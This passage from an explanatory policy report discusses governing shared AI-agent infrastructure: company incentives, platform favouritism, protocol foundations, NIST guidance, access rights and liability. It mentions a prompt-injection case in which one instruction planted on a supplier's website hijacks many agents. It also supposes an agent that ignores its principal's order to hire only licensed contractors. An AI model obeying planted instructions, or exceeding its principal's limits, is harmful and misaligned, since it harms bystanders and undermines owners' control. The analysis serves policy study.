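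The incentive is weaker for risks that spread across many companies, because few customers choose an agent for the protection it gives to strangers. Chan imagines several businesses that manage their stock with agents from the same AI company. An attacker could plant one malicious instruction on a supplier's website and hijack all of their agents. Pooling data from all the businesses might reveal the attack sooner. But suppose this monitoring costs one company $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of damage, of which only $500,000 would have fallen on that company. It would lose money by monitoring.

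In finance, governments provided this kind of protection only after a crisis. The United States created a council to watch for risks across the financial system after 2008, and its securities regulator standardised circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. The July incident loosely fits this pattern, since OpenAI acted only after the agents' traffic had brought down its own package store. Leading AI companies have already agreed to share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, though Chan thinks competition may stop them from sharing enough.

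Even where companies have a strong incentive to build these services, their interests can differ from their users'. They may set the default spending limit too high or make the undo button hard to find. Chan compares this to credit cards, where regulation made it easier to dispute fraudulent charges.

He still gives governments a small role for now. The only task that clearly needs them is confirming that an official ID is genuine, so that a business's agent can show it to a supplier. Otherwise he wants agencies to test agent services and watch for gaps, and to regulate or build something themselves only if they find evidence of failure. His examples from finance show the drawback of waiting, since evidence of a systemic risk may not appear until there is a crisis.

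### When one company runs the service

A single company can act fast. Moltbook went offline, fixed its database and replaced every key within days, without needing anyone's agreement. A company also has a name and address, so people know where to complain.

The same control lets the company watch agents, favour some and exclude others. A marketplace's operator can read every offer agents make there. If it also sells phone chargers, it can learn the lowest price its rivals will accept. Chan lists ways an operator could favour certain agents, such as higher rate limits, faster message delivery and secret exemptions from bot-blocking software.

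If an operator puts its own agents' jobs first, rivals may find it hard to tell the resulting delay from ordinary heavy demand. Suppose a server can finish 100 jobs an hour and receives 90, a third of them from the operator's own agents. If all jobs share one queue, each takes six minutes on average. If the operator's jobs always go first, interrupting others when necessary, they take about 51 seconds and everyone else's take 8.6 minutes.

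Users can leave a service that treats them badly, but an operator can make it hard to leave. Chan points out that a business can't move its Google Maps profile to Yelp, and an agent's reputation might be just as hard to transfer. He had seen no evidence that operators of agent infrastructure were favouring some agents over others or locking agents in, but he recommends that governments monitor for both.

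### An industry foundation

The main agent protocols now belong to the same industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation. It received MCP at its launch and A2A in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). Its founding projects came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By late October, it had 305 member organisations by its own count (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

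Under this arrangement, no single company can change a protocol just to suit its own products. The A2A documentation also has an open licence, so dissatisfied developers could copy it and develop their own version. This gives them little leverage, though, because a protocol is of little use if nobody else's agents use it.

The main objection is that large companies can buy more say than their users have. The Agentic AI Foundation sells its top membership for $350,000. All eight places are taken, and each comes with a guaranteed board seat and influence over the budget and the choice of new projects. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Cornejo, 2025), a message to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, quotes another member's remark that "it looks like a pay for access model". The board's chair, who wrote *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), works for Amazon Web Services, which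 sells computing to people who run agents. The foundation isn't closed to other interests, since Consumer Reports and the government of New South Wales have joined as associate members, according to CFOtech UK, but membership alone doesn't show how much influence they have.

The Agent Name Service, which ties agents to website names, is also moving to the Linux Foundation. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that GoDaddy's people hold three of the five seats on its steering committee. The project must hold an election within a year, after which no company may hold half the seats or more. If the committee still has five seats, GoDaddy could keep at most two.

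A foundation that maintains a protocol doesn't run the services that use it. It can add a field for an agent's identity, but it can't delete a malicious post or suspend the agent that wrote it. Even with a neutral foundation, the companies that own the services would therefore make most decisions about what agents may do.

### A public body

A government can pay for protection that no customer would buy, and it can require companies to take part. But Chan warns that a government may lack the skill to build good infrastructure, that people may avoid a public service for fear of surveillance or censorship, and that lobbying could weaken the service. Public bodies also have their own aims. NIST, the US standards agency, lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the goals of its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), alongside secure and compatible agents.

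So far the US government has mostly given advice. NIST's initiative, which began in February 2026, offers voluntary guidelines and leaves industry to write the standards. In October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and permissions that are minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. The shared login that OpenAI's agents used in the spring would have broken these principles. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology can't yet meet all ten, and it plans to publish a practical guide with worked examples.

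ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST and two security agencies have also recommended ten practices for incidents in AI training and testing. One is to confirm that the problem is contained before agents resume work. If OpenAI had done this before restarting its test in July, it might have noticed that agents could still create folders in the new package store. Another is to notify the government, but companies don't have to follow any of the practices.

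NIST joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member in 2026, so the public body now takes part in the industry one.

### The users themselves

Users can also govern a shared resource without a company or government in charge. In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified eight principles common to fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for generations. Several of these principles are harder to apply when the users are agents.

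| Ostrom's principle | What changes with agents |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | An owner can start more agents, so the limits have to apply to owners |
| Rules that fit local conditions | A new model can change how agents use the resource overnight |
| Users help to make the rules | An owner with 88 agents could outvote 87 owners with one each |
| Users, or people who answer to them, monitor use | Agents can watch all day, but copies of one model may miss the same things |
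| Penalties that start small and grow | A new copy of an agent has a clean record |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Agents can argue at once, but their owners may not know there is a dispute |
| Outside authorities let users organise | A company that owns the machines can overrule the users |
| Large systems consist of smaller groups | Each group must be able to answer for its agents |

Identity binding would let the group count votes and offences by owner, but it wouldn't solve the problem of absent owners. A fisherman who loses a week's catch will change what he does, but someone who has forgotten about an agent won't notice that the group has suspended it. Almost half the Moltbook accounts that Price and colleagues studied acted only once.

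Self-government therefore suits a small group of known owners who expect to share something for years, such as four university departments with one computing cluster. It suits an open board much less. Two groups of agents tried to govern themselves without owners who had to live with the result. The July agents invented holds and vetoes, which others sometimes respected. The agents in the fishery experiment drafted laws that could have saved their group but rarely passed them.

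### The case for letting agents in

All four arrangements leave open whether an operator may refuse an agent that a legitimate user has sent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that operators usually should not. They see the lack of accepted rules about where agents may go as a bigger problem than any lack of technology. Their term "normative infrastructure" covers the laws, norms and everyday practices that would provide those rules. Websites now block agents, often secretly, under rules written for scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. Developers respond by disguising their agents, and both sides waste effort.

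Pattison and colleagues propose three principles:

- Delegation means that people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent.
- Transparency means that platforms disclose how they treat agents, and agents identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them.
- Proportional restriction means that a platform limits agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the mildest means that works.

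Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to someone whom a patient has chosen to make medical decisions. A hospital that ignored this person would be ignoring the patient. On this view, an agent is only the user's choice of tool, like a choice of browser. A platform might reply that it can forbid agents just as it can forbid customers to lend their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. This is less true of the company that makes the agent, which earns money from the access and may compete with the platform. They would forbid an agent to collect training data for its maker on the side, but the maker can profit without collecting any data.

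The load on websites is a more practical worry. Platforms, which have a reason to complain, told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, found that at the peak in 2025 scrapers for training data caused as much as 32 times the traffic of agents that users had sent. Most of the load therefore came from programs the principles would not protect, but a website can restrict only the scrapers if it can tell them from users' agents. Proportional restriction allows limits where the load is a real problem.

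Agents also don't look at the advertisements that pay for much of the web. Pattison and colleagues reply that people may already use ad blockers and that agents could make tiny payments for what they read, though they concede that they have no complete economic plan. A website can survive if some of its visitors block advertisements, but if most of them were agents, it would need those payments to work.

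They accept that some places should be kept for humans, and they think their principles are compatible with Wikipedia volunteers' ban on TomWikiAssist, an agent that wrote and edited articles in March 2026 until the volunteers noticed.

Their approach is hardest to apply to harm that appears only in large groups of agents. It requires restrictions to rest on evidence about the kind of agent in question, such as incidents or safety tests, not speculation. Before July, a service that wanted to stop agents from writing to its store in case they used it to plan an attack would have had little evidence to offer, since a small trial was unlikely to produce a message board. A fairer standard for groups might let operators limit the number of agents and their write access in advance, as long as the limits are the same for every owner's agents.

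### What American law lets operators do

American law currently gives operators most of the power. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, lets a platform sue someone who gets around its technical barriers. Courts have ruled that reading public pages without logging in doesn't violate the Act, but a website's terms of service can still forbid automated access. Operators can also claim that agents are trespassing on their machines, if they can show damage. Pattison and colleagues contrast two such cases. eBay won in 2000 against the operator of a crawler that caused about 1.5% of its daily traffic, while Intel lost in 2003 because a former employee's mass emails hadn't impaired its servers.

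The leading case on agents is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose shopping agents buy from Amazon on behalf of users. A federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but in March 2026 a court temporarily allowed the agents to continue. If the reasoning behind the injunction survives, it points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform.

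Competition law offers limited help. In a 2004 case about the telephone company Verizon, the Supreme Court confirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. An operator takes a bigger risk if it redesigns its service only to shut rivals out. Courts found against the medical company Bard, which had changed its biopsy gun so that other makers' needles no longer fitted. By analogy, a marketplace that broke rivals' shopping agents while promoting its own would be easier to sue than one that blocked all agents for security reasons.

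The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can also act against deception. Pattison and colleagues suggest it could pursue a platform that sells full access and then quietly slows its customers' agents. They don't think the FTC can create a general right of access by itself, since courts have recently struck down some of its major rules.

Congress could create such a right, and in June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act on access to large platforms. As of July, Pattison and colleagues knew of only two federal texts that acknowledged AI agents, a defence law and a committee report, and no state ones. These cases and proposals mostly concern who gets access. None of the cases decides what an operator owes people harmed by the agents it lets in, so general law applies to that question.

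### Who pays when a hired person causes harm

Suppose company A manages blocks of flats and uses an agent to arrange repairs. The agent runs on a model from company C. When a tenant reports a branch hanging over the car park, the agent posts the job on a hiring platform run by company B and picks the cheapest applicant without asking whether he has ever used a chainsaw. He drops the branch on a passer-by, whose treatment costs $40,000.

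The worker is clearly liable if he was careless, but he may have no insurance and be unable to pay the $40,000. The passer-by will therefore look to the companies for compensation.

Company A usually wouldn't be liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, though it might be if a court treated him as an employee. It can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing him and, in many places, for especially dangerous work. A human manager who hired the cheapest stranger for a chainsaw job would probably have been careless. When an agent does the hiring, general law doesn't clearly settle which test applies. A court could ask whether a careful person would have made the same choice, and A would probably lose. It could instead ask whether A was careless to let the agent choose, and A might win if the agent had already arranged a thousand repairs without trouble.

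Company A would have another defence if it had told the agent to use only licensed contractors and the agent had ignored this. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, limits a principal's responsibility when an agent goes beyond its authority. The passer-by could then sue a human agent personally, but not software, so accepting the defence might leave only the worker to pay, which is a good reason for courts to reject it.

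Company B introduced the two sides and took a cut. Its position would be worst if earlier clients had reported the worker as dangerous and B had left his profile up. In the United States, a 1996 law protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but it is less clear how far this covers a platform that also handles payment. B's terms may require A to cover B's losses, but they don't bind the passer-by, who never agreed to them.

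Company C is the furthest from the accident. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless, but it is unsettled whether a language model is a product and what would make one defective. A claim against C would be stronger if C knew that its model often ignored instructions about qualifications. C could reply that A chose the scaffold and gave the agent the power to hire.

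Attribution was simpler in July because OpenAI had made the models, owned the agents and ran the package store. When these roles belong to separate companies, the passer-by first has to find A. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to link agents to a responsible person, partly because people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse.

Some proposed laws would give the agent's business its own legal identity. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for companies that people own and agents run, and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. An injured person could sue such a company. But if A moved its repair agent into a company with $1,000 in the bank, the passer-by might recover only $1,000 of the $40,000. Compulsory insurance would help cover the rest. Hadfield and colleagues think existing law can make people answer for agents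 without giving the agents rights.

The passer-by can at least point to one agent. If agents from a thousand companies overload a server that a clinic depends on, each owner caused about a thousandth of the load, and perhaps none was careless. Only the operator could have capped the total. Making the operator pay for the damage would give it a reason to build the protection that Chan expects companies to neglect, but also a reason to admit only agents from large companies that could reimburse it. That would recreate the walled gardens that Pattison and colleagues want to open. One compromise would be to hold an operator liable only if it failed to take reasonable steps, such as verifying owners and capping their use, and to require it in return to admit any agent that meets the same conditions.
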